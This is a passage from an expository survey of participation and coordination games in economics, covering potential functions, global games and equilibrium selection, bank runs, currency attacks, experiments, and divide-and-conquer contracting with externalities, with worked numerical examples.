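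Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, proved that for a player choosing from ordered options, the best choice moves up with the others' actions, whichever options are available, if and only if the gain from every upward move satisfies single crossing. If a player has several decisions, such as whether to join a standard and how much to spend on developing products for it, the decisions must also reinforce one another.

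Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, relax this second requirement for comparisons between just two situations. It is enough that the decisions reinforce each other in a situation that lies between the two. In their example, a polluting monopolist chooses its output and its research spending, which reinforce each other when there is no policy. That case lies between a research subsidy and a tax on emissions, so output and research are both higher under the subsidy than under the tax, even if they don't reinforce each other under either policy.

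Adding a flat payment or charge can destroy single crossing, whereas a rising sequence keeps rising. If joining carries a charge of 1.5, the sequence becomes −3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. It now crosses zero twice, so everybody joining is no longer an equilibrium. A sequence keeps single crossing under every flat payment and charge only if it never falls. If it falls from 3 to 2, for example, a charge between those two numbers makes the gain positive before the fall and negative after it.

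A similar problem arises under uncertainty. With D = −2, 3, 2, 1, suppose a player thinks that either nobody or one other player will join, with equal chances. The expected gain is (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5, so the player joins. If the player instead thinks that either nobody or all three others will join, again with equal chances, the expected gain is (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, so the player stays out even though expected participation by the others is higher. This can't happen if D rises with the number of other participants, because moving probability from a smaller number to a larger one then never lowers the expected gain.

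Quah and Strulovici (2010), in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, explain why such failures occur. An expected gain is a weighted sum, and the sum of two single crossing functions need not be single crossing. They found the exact condition for such sums to be single crossing. Wherever one function is negative and the other positive, the loss from the first must not grow relative to the gain from the second as participation rises. Two rising functions always meet this condition.

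Alternatively, we can restrict what players believe. Single crossing still holds if, as participation rises, the odds of every larger number of participants against every smaller number rise or stay the same. In the example, the odds of one other participant against none dropped from even to zero. If the player instead expected none, one or three others with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, those odds would still be even, and the expected gain would be 0.75. The restriction holds when the others join independently with the same probability p and p rises. The expected gain then changes sign only once, at p ≈ 0.16. The restriction can fail when the others act together, for instance because they all read the same news.

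In *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, Athey examines this trade-off for decisions under uncertainty in general. A researcher who assumes less about payoffs has to assume more about probabilities. The trade-off matters in participation games where players have private information, because each player must then guess how many others will join.

### One function for everybody

Monderer and Shapley (1996) approached equilibrium differently. They looked for a single function of all the players' choices that changes, whenever one player switches, by exactly what that player gains. They called games that have such a function potential games. In a participation game with identical players, the potential function is easy to find. Set it to zero when nobody takes part, and add the gain of each player who joins:

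P(m) = D(0) + D(1) + … + D(m − 1),

where m is the number of participants.

| Profile | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | −3 | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Hump-shaped | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An outcome is an equilibrium when no single player can raise P by switching. The rising profile has a peak at each end, the falling profile has one at two participants, and the hump-shaped profile has peaks at nobody and at three, which match the equilibria found earlier. Since P must be highest somewhere, every game with a potential function has an equilibrium without randomising, whatever the slope of D. If players switch one at a time and only when they gain, P rises with each switch, so the switching must stop. Players in the falling profile then settle at two participants, whereas they join and leave for ever if they all move at once.

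Under complementarity, D rises with m, so the slope of P increases and P can have peaks only at the two ends. If D falls with m instead, the slope of P decreases, and P has either one peak or two neighbouring peaks of equal height.

In the public-good examples, P(m) equals b(m) − 4m, the project's benefit to one player minus the total cost to all contributors. The total payoff is 4b(m) − 4m, because all four players benefit. Potential and welfare can therefore peak in different places. In the falling profile, P is highest with two contributors, but total payoff is highest with three or four. The peaks are in the same place when all players have the same payoff. Milgrom and Roberts describe managers who each receive the firm's whole profit, which makes profit itself a potential function. The managers can still get stuck at a low peak, where no manager can raise profit alone.

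Players need not be identical. For Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan, the potential P is the project's worth to one player minus the sum of the contributors' individual costs. P is 2 when Ann and Bob contribute, 1 when Cat joins them and 3 when all four contribute. The smallest and largest equilibria are again peaks of P. The largest has the higher potential, which matters for some theories of which equilibrium people will choose.

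A potential function requires that any two players affect each other's gains equally. Suppose a department store's opening in a shopping centre adds 5 to a café's gain from opening, while the café's opening adds only 1 to the department store's gain. If the department store opens first, the two gains add up to 4 more than if the café opens first. No function can match both sums, because both sequences start with the two businesses closed and end with them open. The game is still supermodular, so it has a smallest and a largest equilibrium.

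## From 1993: How private information selects one equilibrium

In the rising profile of the four-player example, nobody joining and everybody joining are both equilibria, and the players can't work out which to expect. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed that this ambiguity depends on the players knowing the payoffs exactly. They studied two-player, two-action games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, and called them global games. As the errors shrink towards zero, only one equilibrium remains. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) extended the argument to many players and applied it to currency crises, bank runs and corporate debt.

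### Eliminating choices from both ends

Suppose the gain from joining also depends on a state θ, such as the demand for what the group produces. A player who joins when k others do gains D(k) + θ, where D(k) is −3, −1, 1 and 4 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose also that everybody knows θ. If θ is above 3, a player gains by joining even if nobody else does. If θ is below −4, a player loses by joining even if everyone else does. If θ is between −4 and 3, nobody joining and everybody joining are both equilibria.

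Now suppose each player sees only a signal, which is θ plus an error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The players' errors are independent, and before seeing their signals the players consider all values of θ equally likely. Each player's best estimate of θ is then their own signal.

A player with a signal above 3 joins, because that player expects to gain whatever the others do. A player with a signal of 2.5 knows that some of the others may have signals above 3, and expects to gain about 1.27 by joining even if nobody with a signal below 3 joins. The same calculation gives a positive gain for every signal above 2.09. If everyone with a signal above 2.09 joins, then everyone with a signal above 1.48 expects to gain by joining, and so on. The argument also works upwards from −4, because players with very low signals stay out, which discourages those with slightly higher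 ones.

| Round of reasoning | Players join if their signal is above | Players stay out if their signal is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | 2.09 | −2.99 |
| 3 | 1.48 | −2.30 |
| 4 | 1.05 | −1.81 |
| 5 | 0.74 | −1.44 |

After 25 rounds, both limits are within 0.01 of −0.25. The only strategy left is to join if your signal is above −0.25 and stay out if it is below.

Smaller errors do not change this result. If the errors are at most 0.1, each limit moves by at most 0.2 per round. The reasoning then takes more rounds, but it still ends at −0.25. The two equilibria return only when there are no errors. Morris and Shin describe this as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences.

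Suppose θ is −1. The equilibrium in which everybody joins needs common knowledge that θ is high enough, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Even tiny private errors destroy this common knowledge. If the errors are at most 0.1, each player knows that θ is at least −1.2, so each knows that everybody would gain from joining if all the others joined. Each player also knows that the others know that θ is at least −1.4, and that the others know that everyone knows it is at least −1.6. Every further layer lowers the bound by 0.2, so after fifteen layers the players can no longer rule out a state of −4, below which nobody would join.

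### The player at the threshold

We can find the threshold without going through the rounds. A player whose signal is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between joining and staying out. The others who join are those with higher signals, so this player needs to know how likely it is that none, one, two or all three of the others have higher signals. The four errors come from the same distribution, and a player's own signal says nothing about whether that player's error was the largest, the smallest or one of the two in between. Each number of participants therefore has a probability of ¼, and the expected gain is

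(−3 − 1 + 1 + 4)/4 + θ = 0.25 + θ,

which is zero at θ = −0.25. With n players, the threshold is

θ* = −[D(0) + D(1) + … + D(n − 1)]/n.

This calculation does not depend on the size of the errors or the shape of their distribution. In a very large population, the average runs over all shares of participants from 0 to 1.

Morris and Shin point out that players can reach the same decisions by a rule of thumb. Each player estimates θ from their signal, treats every number of other participants as equally likely, and chooses whichever action is then better. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace, who proposed treating unknown events as equally likely. These beliefs are wrong away from the threshold. With errors of at most 1, a player with a signal of 2 can be sure that the others' signals are all above 0 and that all three will join. But this player would also join by following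 the rule of thumb, so the mistake does no harm.

The threshold is also the value of θ at which the two equilibria have equal potential. Adding θ to each participant's gain changes the potential of full participation from 1 to 1 + 4θ, while the potential of nobody joining stays at 0. Full participation therefore has the higher potential exactly when θ is above −0.25, so the global game selects the equilibrium with the higher potential.

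The selected equilibrium need not be the one with the higher payoffs. If all four players knew that θ = −1, there would be an equilibrium in which everybody joined and each got 12. When they observe θ with small private errors, they all stay out and get nothing. The selection depends on the gains from joining, so it is not affected by the benefit that participants provide to outsiders.

Letting players tell each other their signals before choosing does not always help. Morris and Shin discuss a two-player investment game in which investing gives the other player a small extra payoff δ, whatever that player does. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both players report their signals truthfully and then invest whenever it is efficient. If δ is positive, each player wants the other to invest even when they don't plan to invest themselves, so their reports are no longer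 fully credible. Public goods resemble the case of positive δ, because people who don't contribute still benefit from every contribution.

### Two players and risk dominance

In the two-depositor bank described earlier, a depositor gains θ by staying if the other stays and θ − 1 if the other runs. The average of the two is θ − ½, so depositors stay if their signals are above ½. Van Damme and Carlsson used this example to introduce their result. In their general result, the selected equilibrium is the risk-dominant one. Harsanyi and Selten had introduced risk dominance to compare equilibria. When both players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action.

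The result also covers players with different payoffs. Suppose one firm loses 3 by adopting a new standard alone and gains 1 if both adopt it, while a second firm loses 1 alone and gains 4 if both adopt. The first firm adopts only if it thinks there is at least a 75 per cent chance that the second will, while the second needs a chance of only 20 per cent. When signals are private, the firms' beliefs at their thresholds need not be 50 per cent each, but they must add up to 100 per cent. This is because the probability the first firm gives to the second's signal being above its threshold equals the probability the second gives to the first's signal being below its threshold. The required chances add up to 95 per cent, so both firms adopt. If they added up to more than 100 per cent, neither would.

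### Currency attacks and loans

In a model Morris and Shin published in 1998, a government can defend a fixed exchange rate against a few speculators but not against all of them, so each speculator wants to attack only if enough others do.

Suppose that attacking a currency costs 1 and pays 5 if the currency falls, which happens if the share of speculators who attack is at least θ. If everybody knows that θ is between 0 and 1, the currency may survive or collapse. Now suppose each speculator observes θ with a small private error. A speculator at the threshold between attacking and not attacking thinks every share of attackers is equally likely, so they believe the attack will succeed with probability 1 − θ. Their expected payoff from attacking, 5(1 − θ) − 1, is positive if θ is below 0.8, so the currency falls when θ is below 0.8 and survives when it is above.

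A line of credit can protect the currency even if the government never uses it. Suppose it raises the share of speculators needed for a successful attack by 10 percentage points in every state. The threshold then falls to 0.7. At θ = 0.75, an attack by 85 per cent of speculators would still succeed, but nobody attacks, because each speculator now expects too few others to join.

The same reasoning shows that collateral can make a loan riskier. Suppose lenders who renew a loan get 1 if the borrower's project succeeds and nothing if it fails, while lenders who refuse get collateral worth κ. The project succeeds if the share of lenders who refuse is below θ. A lender at the threshold thinks success has probability θ, so lenders renew if θ is above κ. Raising the collateral from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the project fail in more states, although each lender loses less when it does. In a numerical example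 by Morris and Shin, extra collateral lowers the value of the debt when there is little collateral and raises it when there is a lot.

### Bank runs

Depositors who fear a run also want to act as the others do, but only up to a point. In Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, a bank invests its deposits in projects that pay off later and promises a fixed amount to anyone who withdraws early. The lecture notes *Bank Runs* work through an example by Diamond. Each depositor puts in 1 and can withdraw 1.28 early. A quarter of depositors need their money early, and money that stays invested doubles. The depositors who wait share what is left.

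The table adds the payoff from withdrawing, assuming that everyone who withdraws gets an equal share if the bank runs out of cash.

| Share who withdraw early | Payoff from withdrawing | Payoff from waiting | Gain from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.81 | −0.53 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 1.44 | −0.16 |
| 75% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 78% | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

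The gain from withdrawing is largest when about 78 per cent of depositors withdraw, which is when the bank just runs out of money. Beyond that point, depositors who wait get nothing, and each additional person in the queue leaves less for the others in it. Withdrawals are therefore not strategic complements throughout. The step-by-step elimination can fail because it relied on a player's gain always rising as more of the others join, which made the most pessimistic and most optimistic beliefs easy to identify.

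Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, get around this problem. They assume that depositors receive private signals about the bank's investments. As more depositors withdraw, the gain from withdrawing eventually falls, but once positive it stays positive, which is the single crossing property. Suppose every other depositor withdraws if their signal is below some threshold. A depositor with a lower signal then expects more withdrawals, and the expected gain from withdrawing changes sign only once as the signal varies. The best response is therefore also a threshold, and a depositor at the common threshold again treats every share of withdrawals by those who could wait as equally likely.

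This shows that there is one equilibrium in which everybody uses the same threshold, but there might be others in which depositors follow more complicated rules. Goldstein and Pauzner rule these out by assuming that the errors are uniform. With uniform errors, a slightly better signal removes some bad states from the range a depositor considers possible and adds equally likely better ones, which makes neighbouring signals easy to compare. Morris and Shin show that there is still a single threshold under a wider class of errors, but they do not know whether the other equilibria can be ruled out there.

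With a single equilibrium, we can calculate how the promised payment affects the risk of a run. Suppose the return on money left in the bank varies and depositors care only about the expected amount of money they receive. If the bank promises 1.28, depositors run unless each unit left in the bank grows to at least 2.77, so the bank in the table would suffer a run. If it promises 1.10, they run only if the return is below 1.60, and if it promises 1, only if it is below 1. A bank that pays more to people who need their money early is therefore more exposed to panic. Goldstein and Pauzner find conditions under which banks still make people better off, and design a contract that weighs the benefit of higher early payments against the risk of a run.

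*Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* later applied the model to regulation. Depositors get signals about how much the bank would recover if it had to call in its loans early. They run if the signal is below a threshold that depends on the deposit contract, the bank's balance sheet and its profitability.

### Uniqueness without complementarity

Other models do not require complementarity but need players to differ more. In *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information* (Mason and Valentinyi, 2003), each player's gain from joining has a private part that differs between players and a part that depends on how many others join. If the private parts are independent, players learn nothing from their own part about what the others will do. Players with a higher private part therefore always have a stronger incentive to join, and everyone uses a threshold,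 whatever the shape of D(k).

There is then a single equilibrium if the private components vary enough. Suppose the gains follow the hump-shaped profile −2, 3, 1 and −1, plus a normally distributed private component with mean zero. If its standard deviation is above about 2.15, all four players can share only one threshold in equilibrium. That is a lot of variation compared with gains that range from −2 to 3, whereas the errors in a global game can be as small as we like.

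When participation discourages others from joining, known differences between players can also lead to one equilibrium. Harrison proves this in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* for games in which everybody knows whose payoffs from joining are higher. As the errors vanish, players join at different thresholds, ordered by those differences. In the falling profile, if each player is very slightly keener than the next, the thresholds for θ are about −4, −1, 1 and 3, from the keenest player to the least keen. At θ = 0 the two keenest players join, rather than any two of the four.

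### When the errors affect the outcome

With identical payoffs and complementarity, the threshold stays the same even if some players are much better informed than others. In Morris and Shin's three-player example, the gain from joining is θ if both others join, θ − z if one does and θ − 1 if neither does. If z is 0.8, these gains average θ − 0.6, so the threshold should be 0.6.

Suppose that players 1 and 2 have far more precise signals than player 3. At the threshold, player 1 assigns probability 0.3 to both others joining, 0.5 to exactly one joining and 0.2 to neither joining. Player 3 knows that players 1 and 2 will almost certainly make the same choice, and assigns probability 0.4 to both joining and 0.6 to neither joining. No player considers zero, one and two others joining equally likely, but the expected gain is θ − 0.6 under both sets of probabilities, so the threshold is still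 0.6.

When players have different payoffs, the details of the errors can matter. In a model of currency attacks by Corsetti, Dasgupta, Morris and Shin, with one large speculator and many small ones, the outcome depends on whose signals are more precise. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that as the errors vanish, a game with complementarities has only one equilibrium left, for any number of players and actions. The remaining equilibrium may depend on the distribution of the errors, but they also find conditions on payoffs under which it does not.

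The same payoffs can therefore lead to different predictions if the error distributions differ. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2009), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that the selected equilibrium depends only on the payoffs in the actual state and on the distribution of the errors, so it is the same whether the modeller treats demand, costs or interest rates as the uncertain state, and whatever the payoffs would be in other states.

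Networks can also divide players into groups with different thresholds. *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion* (Leister, Zenou and Zhou, 2021) models the adoption of a technology whose value to each person depends on θ and on how many of their neighbours adopt it. For example, four people might all be friends with one another, and three others likewise, with one friendship linking the two groups. Each adopter gains θ, plus 1 for every friend who adopts. In the global game, the group of four adopts if θ is above −1.5, and the group of three if θ is above −1.33.

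At θ = −1.4, only the group of four adopts. If everybody knew θ, nobody adopting and all seven adopting would both be equilibria, so the selected equilibrium is neither the smallest nor the largest. Leister and colleagues also show that a small subsidy to one person changes adoption throughout that person's group but not in other groups.

### More than two actions

Adding a third option can change which of the original two equilibria the players choose, even if nobody uses it. Basteck and colleagues give the example of lenders who can withdraw their money or renew an unsecured loan. With only these two options, the global game selects the inefficient equilibrium in which they all withdraw. If lenders can also renew in exchange for collateral, it selects the one in which they all renew without collateral.

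In games with more than two actions, private errors can also leave more than one equilibrium. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner assume that all payoffs depend on a single state and that higher states always favour higher actions. Errors could instead affect payoffs in many ways at once. For two players with such errors, Veiel showed in 2025 that uniqueness can fail because of better response cycles, in which the players take turns switching to actions that are better for them and eventually return to where they started. The step-by-step elimination can then go in a circle instead of narrowing to one outcome.

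Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, proves that in a two-player game with complementarities, a cycle needs at least six steps and at least three actions for each player. Cycles therefore cannot occur in two-player participation games, where each player has only two actions. Golden also rules out cycles, for any number of actions, when each player's payoff is a value for their own action multiplied by a factor that depends on the other's action. The other player's action can then change how much a player gains from switching, or reverse that player's whole ranking of actions, but cannot reorder the ranking in any other way. An investment game might have this form if a single measure of market conditions scaled all the returns. Without this restriction cycles can occur, as Golden shows with a three-action game that has a six-step cycle.

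### Public information

The main objection to global games is that people see much of the same information, such as prices, statistics and news, and a sufficiently precise public signal brings back several equilibria.

Morris and Shin work this out for a large population in which a person gains θ + l − 1 by investing if a share l of the others invest. Everybody sees a public signal whose error has standard deviation τ, and each person also sees a private signal whose error has standard deviation σ. Both errors are normally distributed. There is only one equilibrium, whatever the public signal says, if

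(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

For the equilibrium to be unique, σ has to be below about 0.035 if τ is 0.1, and below about 0.00035 if τ is 0.01. So when τ falls by a factor of ten, the limit on σ falls by a factor of about a hundred. If τ and σ are both 0.1 and the public signal is 0.5, there are equilibria in which people invest when their estimate of θ is above roughly 0, 0.5 or 1, which is almost as much ambiguity as when everyone knows θ.

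Public news matters even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose τ is 0.3 and σ is 0.2, which satisfies the condition. If the public signal is 0.5, people invest when they estimate θ to be above 0.5. If the signal falls to 0.4, the average person's estimate falls by only about 0.03, but the threshold rises to about 0.69. People know that everybody else has seen the news too, so they expect others to be more cautious, and expect others to expect the same. Morris and Shin suggest that this could explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements.

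They also cite Michael Chwe's evidence from advertising. He found that advertisers pay more per viewer for programmes with very large audiences, such as the Super Bowl, and that those who do sell products people want to use or consume together, such as computers and beer, rather than batteries. The advertisers seem to be paying for each viewer to know that many others are watching, though they may have other reasons to value a large audience.

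The objection is stronger if the public information comes from asset prices that reflect what traders know, because more precise private signals then make prices more informative too. If the two kinds of signal always have the same precision, so that τ equals σ, the condition for uniqueness fails once σ is below about 0.33. Better private information then takes us further from a single equilibrium. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, attribute this criticism to Atkeson, to Angeletos and Werning, and to Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski.

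In their earlier survey, Morris and Shin had argued that multiple equilibria arise because models assume, for simplicity, that everyone knows the state and is certain what the others will do. In 2007 they pointed out that nobody knows exactly what the signals in these models correspond to in real life, which makes it hard to settle arguments about how precise the signals are. They proposed stating the conditions for a unique equilibrium in terms of players' beliefs about one another instead. Uniqueness then depends on whether people near the threshold are unsure how their own assessment compares with others', whatever the source of their information. This makes the condition clearer, but public prices can still remove that uncertainty.

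Basak and colleagues instead ask what happens when people's information becomes more alike. They begin with the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which many commentators blamed on depositors reading the same messages on Twitter. They show that a stronger correlation between depositors' signals can make the largest possible run smaller.

Suppose the bank's health is ½ and each of two depositors sees a signal of −½, ½ or 3/2. They run if they see −½ and stay if they see 3/2, so the largest possible run depends on whether those who see ½ also run. Each depositor has a 20 per cent chance of seeing −½, a 60 per cent chance of seeing ½ and a 20 per cent chance of seeing 3/2, and the two signals are at first independent. If those who see ½ run, a depositor who sees ½ faces an 80 per cent chance that the other will run. Now suppose that pairs in which one sees −½ and the other 3/2, along with some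 pairs in which both see ½, are replaced with pairs whose signals are one step apart. The correlation rises, but a depositor who sees ½ is now more likely to be paired with someone who sees 3/2 and stays, so the chance that the other runs falls to 73 per cent.

Basak and colleagues therefore define similarity by what each player believes. Information becomes more similar if each player, whatever signal they receive, thinks it more likely that another player received the same signal and less likely that the other received any particular different one. They prove that, in a class of games with complementarities, information becomes more similar exactly when it enlarges the set of equilibria in which everybody follows the same rule, so that the highest equilibrium participation rises and the lowest falls. A regulator who fears the worst equilibrium would therefore prefer depositors to have less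 similar information, while one who expects the best equilibrium would prefer more similar information. In congestion games, where participation discourages others, more similar information shrinks this set of equilibria instead.

### Thresholds in the laboratory

Public information might make markets less predictable if it allows several equilibria. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels designed an experiment to test this in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), and published the results in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004).

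Each session had 15 participants, who made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds. For each decision, the computer drew a state Y between 10 and 90. Participants chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid Y if enough of them chose it and nothing otherwise. The safe payment was 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The higher Y was, the fewer people the risky option needed. In one version, it needed nine people when Y was 20, six when Y was 40 and three when Y was 60. In some sessions everybody saw Y, while in others each participant saw only a private signal within 10 of it.

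When everybody knows Y, there are several equilibria. In the one that is best for the participants, they take the risk whenever Y is above the safe payment. Someone who considers every number of other risk-takers equally likely would be more cautious. In the version described above, that person would take the risk only when Y is above about 33 if the safe payment is 20, and above about 60 if it is 50.

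Heinemann and colleagues found that participants used thresholds whether their information was public or private, with only small differences between the two. With public information, the thresholds lay between the global-game prediction and the best equilibrium, so people took the risk somewhat more often than the theory predicts. With private information, they were closer to the prediction. When the payoffs changed, the thresholds moved in the direction the theory predicts. They were about as predictable with public information as with private, and public information helped participants slightly. According to *Sunspots in Global Games*, an experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter published in 2007 also found behaviour close to the theory's predictions.

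These results support the threshold as a forecast more than they support the reasoning behind it. The elimination argument does not apply when everybody sees Y, yet participants behaved much as they did with private information. They may have relied on something like the rule of thumb, or learned from one round to the next what the others would do, an opportunity that depositors in a real bank run do not have.

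## From 1999: Contracts that secure participation

The depositors and speculators in global games take their payoffs as given. In many participation games, someone with a stake in the outcome can change the payoffs by paying or charging people to join. The owner of a network sets a subscription price, a raider bids for a company's shares, and a manufacturer pays shops not to stock a rival's product. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) brought ten such settings, which economists had mostly studied separately, into one model.

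In the model, a principal publicly offers each of several agents a contract that states what the agent will do and how much money changes hands. The agents then accept or reject at the same time. Each agent's payoff depends on what the others sign, but the terms of each contract do not, so the principal can't, for example, promise one agent a refund if another refuses. If agents choose only whether to sign, this is a participation game in which the principal can shift each player's D(k) up or down by a fixed amount that may differ between players.

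Segal calls externalities increasing if an agent's gain from signing grows as more of the others sign, and decreasing if it shrinks. In a participation game, these are strategic complementarity and strategic substitutability, respectively. The terms do not indicate whether signers help or harm anyone else. If a raider will improve a company after a takeover, each share becomes more valuable as more shareholders sell to the raider, so a shareholder has less reason to sell, and externalities are decreasing. If the raider will loot the company instead, those who keep their shares lose more as others sell, so a shareholder has more reason to sell, and externalities are increasing.

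### Charging for the principal's favourite equilibrium

In the four-player example with the rising profile, the gain from joining is −3, −1, 1 and 4 when zero, one, two and three others join. Suppose players can join only by signing with the principal, who cares only about money. If there are several equilibria, suppose the players choose the one she likes best, as Segal assumed in 1999.

A player who expects the other three to sign gains 4 by signing. The principal therefore charges each player 4 and collects 16. Each player ends up with 9, the same as a player would get by refusing while the others sign.

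The principal's charges depend on how well off an agent would be after refusing, which can distort how many agents she signs. In the falling profile, the gains are 4, 1, −1 and −3. If she signs one agent, she can charge 4. If she signs two, she can charge each only 1, and to sign three or four she has to pay them. So she signs one, and total payoffs are 28, although three or four contributors would produce 52. Each extra contributor makes refusing more attractive, because agents who refuse still benefit from the public good.

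Segal proves a general version of this for settings where the total payoff depends only on how much trade occurs. The principal signs up no more than the efficient number of people when signers benefit those who refuse, and no fewer when signers harm them. If signers don't affect those who refuse, as with a network that only subscribers can use, she signs up an efficient number.

### Divide and conquer

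When each player has to pay 4, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs and the principal collects nothing. She may therefore want contracts that make full participation the only equilibrium. Segal (1997) derived the best contracts of this kind in an earlier draft of *Contracting with Externalities*. The argument for the rising profile goes as follows.

1. Nobody signing must not be an equilibrium, so at least one player must want to sign alone. Signing alone costs a player 3, so the principal has to pay someone 3.
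2. Because incentives rise, that player will sign whatever the others do. But that player signing alone must not be an equilibrium either, so someone else must want to sign alongside one other player. That costs 1, so the principal pays a second player 1.
3. A third player can count on these two and gains 1 by signing, so the principal charges that player 1.
4. The fourth player can count on all three and gains 4, so the principal charges 4.

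The principal makes each offer very slightly better than this to break ties. She pays out 4 and takes in 5, so she is left with 1. For n identical players, her takings are

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(n − 1),

which is the change in the potential function when everybody joins instead of nobody. Economists call this method divide and conquer. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture on such problems, adds that no contracts that guarantee full participation can do better for the principal than the best ranking of this kind.

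| Profile | What the principal requires | Terms for the four players | Principal's net takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Full participation is an equilibrium | Each pays 4 | 16 |
| Rising | Full participation is the only equilibrium | One receives 3, one receives 1, one pays 1, one pays 4 | 1 |
| Rising | The same, with equal terms for all | Each receives 3 | −12 |
| Falling | Full participation is an equilibrium | Each receives 3 | −12 |
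| Falling | Full participation is the only equilibrium | Each receives 3 | −12 |

The four players are identical, so the principal can rank them in any order, but under the ranked contracts they end up with 16, 14, 12 and 9. She needs to protect only the first against the risk of signing alone, because each of the others can count on at least one player ahead of them. Paying all four enough to sign alone would cost her 13 more. Any two players form a tipping set in Heal and Kunreuther's sense, and the ranking also shows that the second of them needs a payment of only 1.

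In the falling profile, ranking doesn't help. Suppose the principal charged the first player 4 and the second 1, and paid the third 1 and the fourth 3. Each would be willing to sign if only those ranked earlier had signed. But once all four had signed, the first player would lose 3 from taking part on top of the 4 already charged, and would do better to refuse. To keep each player in when the other three are in, the principal has to pay all four players 3 each. That payment also makes signing the better choice when fewer of the others sign, so full participation is the only equilibrium, and ruling out the others costs the principal nothing extra. Halac says that planning for the worst equilibrium "has no bite" in this case.

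Unequal treatment thus results from complementarity combined with the need to rule out other equilibria. When the incentive to join rises as more players join, a player is most reluctant to join alone, and only one player has to be willing to do that. When the incentive falls as more players join, a player is most reluctant to join after everyone else has, and every player is in that position in the outcome the principal wants.

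### Banning unequal offers

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined the effects of preventing the principal from steering agents towards her preferred equilibrium and from offering different contracts to different agents. Both restrictions reduce participation if agents are keener to sign when others do, but have little or no effect if agents are less keen to sign when others do.

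One of Segal's applications shows why such restrictions might be useful. A seller offers its customers money to promise that they will not buy from a rival. Suppose there are four buyers, and the rival will enter the market only if at least three are free to buy from it. If the rival enters, each free buyer is better off by 5. If it stays away, the seller earns 3 from each of the four. A buyer who signs can't benefit from the rival's entry, so before any payment, the gain from signing is −5 if zero or one other buyer signs and 0 if two or three do.

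If the seller can steer the buyers, all four sign without payment, because a single buyer who refuses can't bring the rival in. The seller earns 12, although each buyer would be 5 better off if they all refused. If the seller can't steer them, it pays two buyers 5 each, which is enough to keep the rival out, and keeps 2. The other two buyers receive nothing and lose 5 each, so the seller and the four buyers together are 8 worse off than if the rival had entered. If the seller also has to make everyone the same offer, it would have to pay all four buyers 5 each, or 20 in total, so it gives up and the rival enters.

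Segal finds that both restrictions typically reduce inefficiency, but they would do harm in the rising profile. A principal who had to treat all four players equally would lose 12 by securing their participation, so she would abandon a project that yields a total payoff of 52. Banning discrimination helps when contracts draw in too many people but does harm when they draw in too few.

### Whom to pay first

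When players differ, the order in which the principal ranks them may affect how much she keeps. It does not in the earlier example with Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan, who differ only in their costs of contributing. If she ranks them in that order, she charges Ann 1 and Bob 1, pays Cat 1 and charges Dan 2, which leaves her with 3. If she reverses the order, she pays Dan 5 and Cat 3, and charges Bob 3 and Ann 8, which again leaves 3. The total is the change in the potential function from nobody contributing to everybody contributing, which is the same for every order. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) notes that Segal proved this in 2003 for games with such a function.

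The order of signing matters when players affect one another unequally. *Contracting with heterogeneous externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2012) studied games in which a player's gain depends on who else takes part. In the earlier example, the department store adds 5 to the café's gain and the café adds 1 to the store's. Suppose that each would lose 3 by opening alone. If the developer of the shopping centre signs the store first, it pays the store 3 and charges the café 2, a net cost of 1. If it signs the café first, it pays the café 3 and the store 2, a net cost of 5.

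Of any two players, the developer can charge the later one for the benefit of the other's presence, but not the earlier one. It therefore wants the player who benefits more from the other to come later. Bernstein and Winter describe these comparisons as matches in a tournament that determines the players' ranking. Suppose the tenants are a cinema, a gym and a bookshop.

| Tenant | Benefit from the cinema | Benefit from the gym | Benefit from the bookshop |
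|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | – | 2 | 0 |
| Gym | 1 | – | 0 |
| Bookshop | 10 | 3 | – |

The cinema is the most popular tenant because it adds 11 to the others' gains, compared with 5 for the gym. But the cinema benefits more from the gym than the gym does from the cinema, so the gym should come first. The developer can charge 15 for these benefits in the order gym, cinema, bookshop, but only 14 in the order cinema, gym, bookshop. Bernstein and Winter conclude that popularity alone does not give the best ranking.

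Sometimes the developer has to rank at least one pair the wrong way round. For example, the cinema might benefit more from the gym than the gym does from the cinema, and the same might be true of the gym with the bookshop and the bookshop with the cinema.

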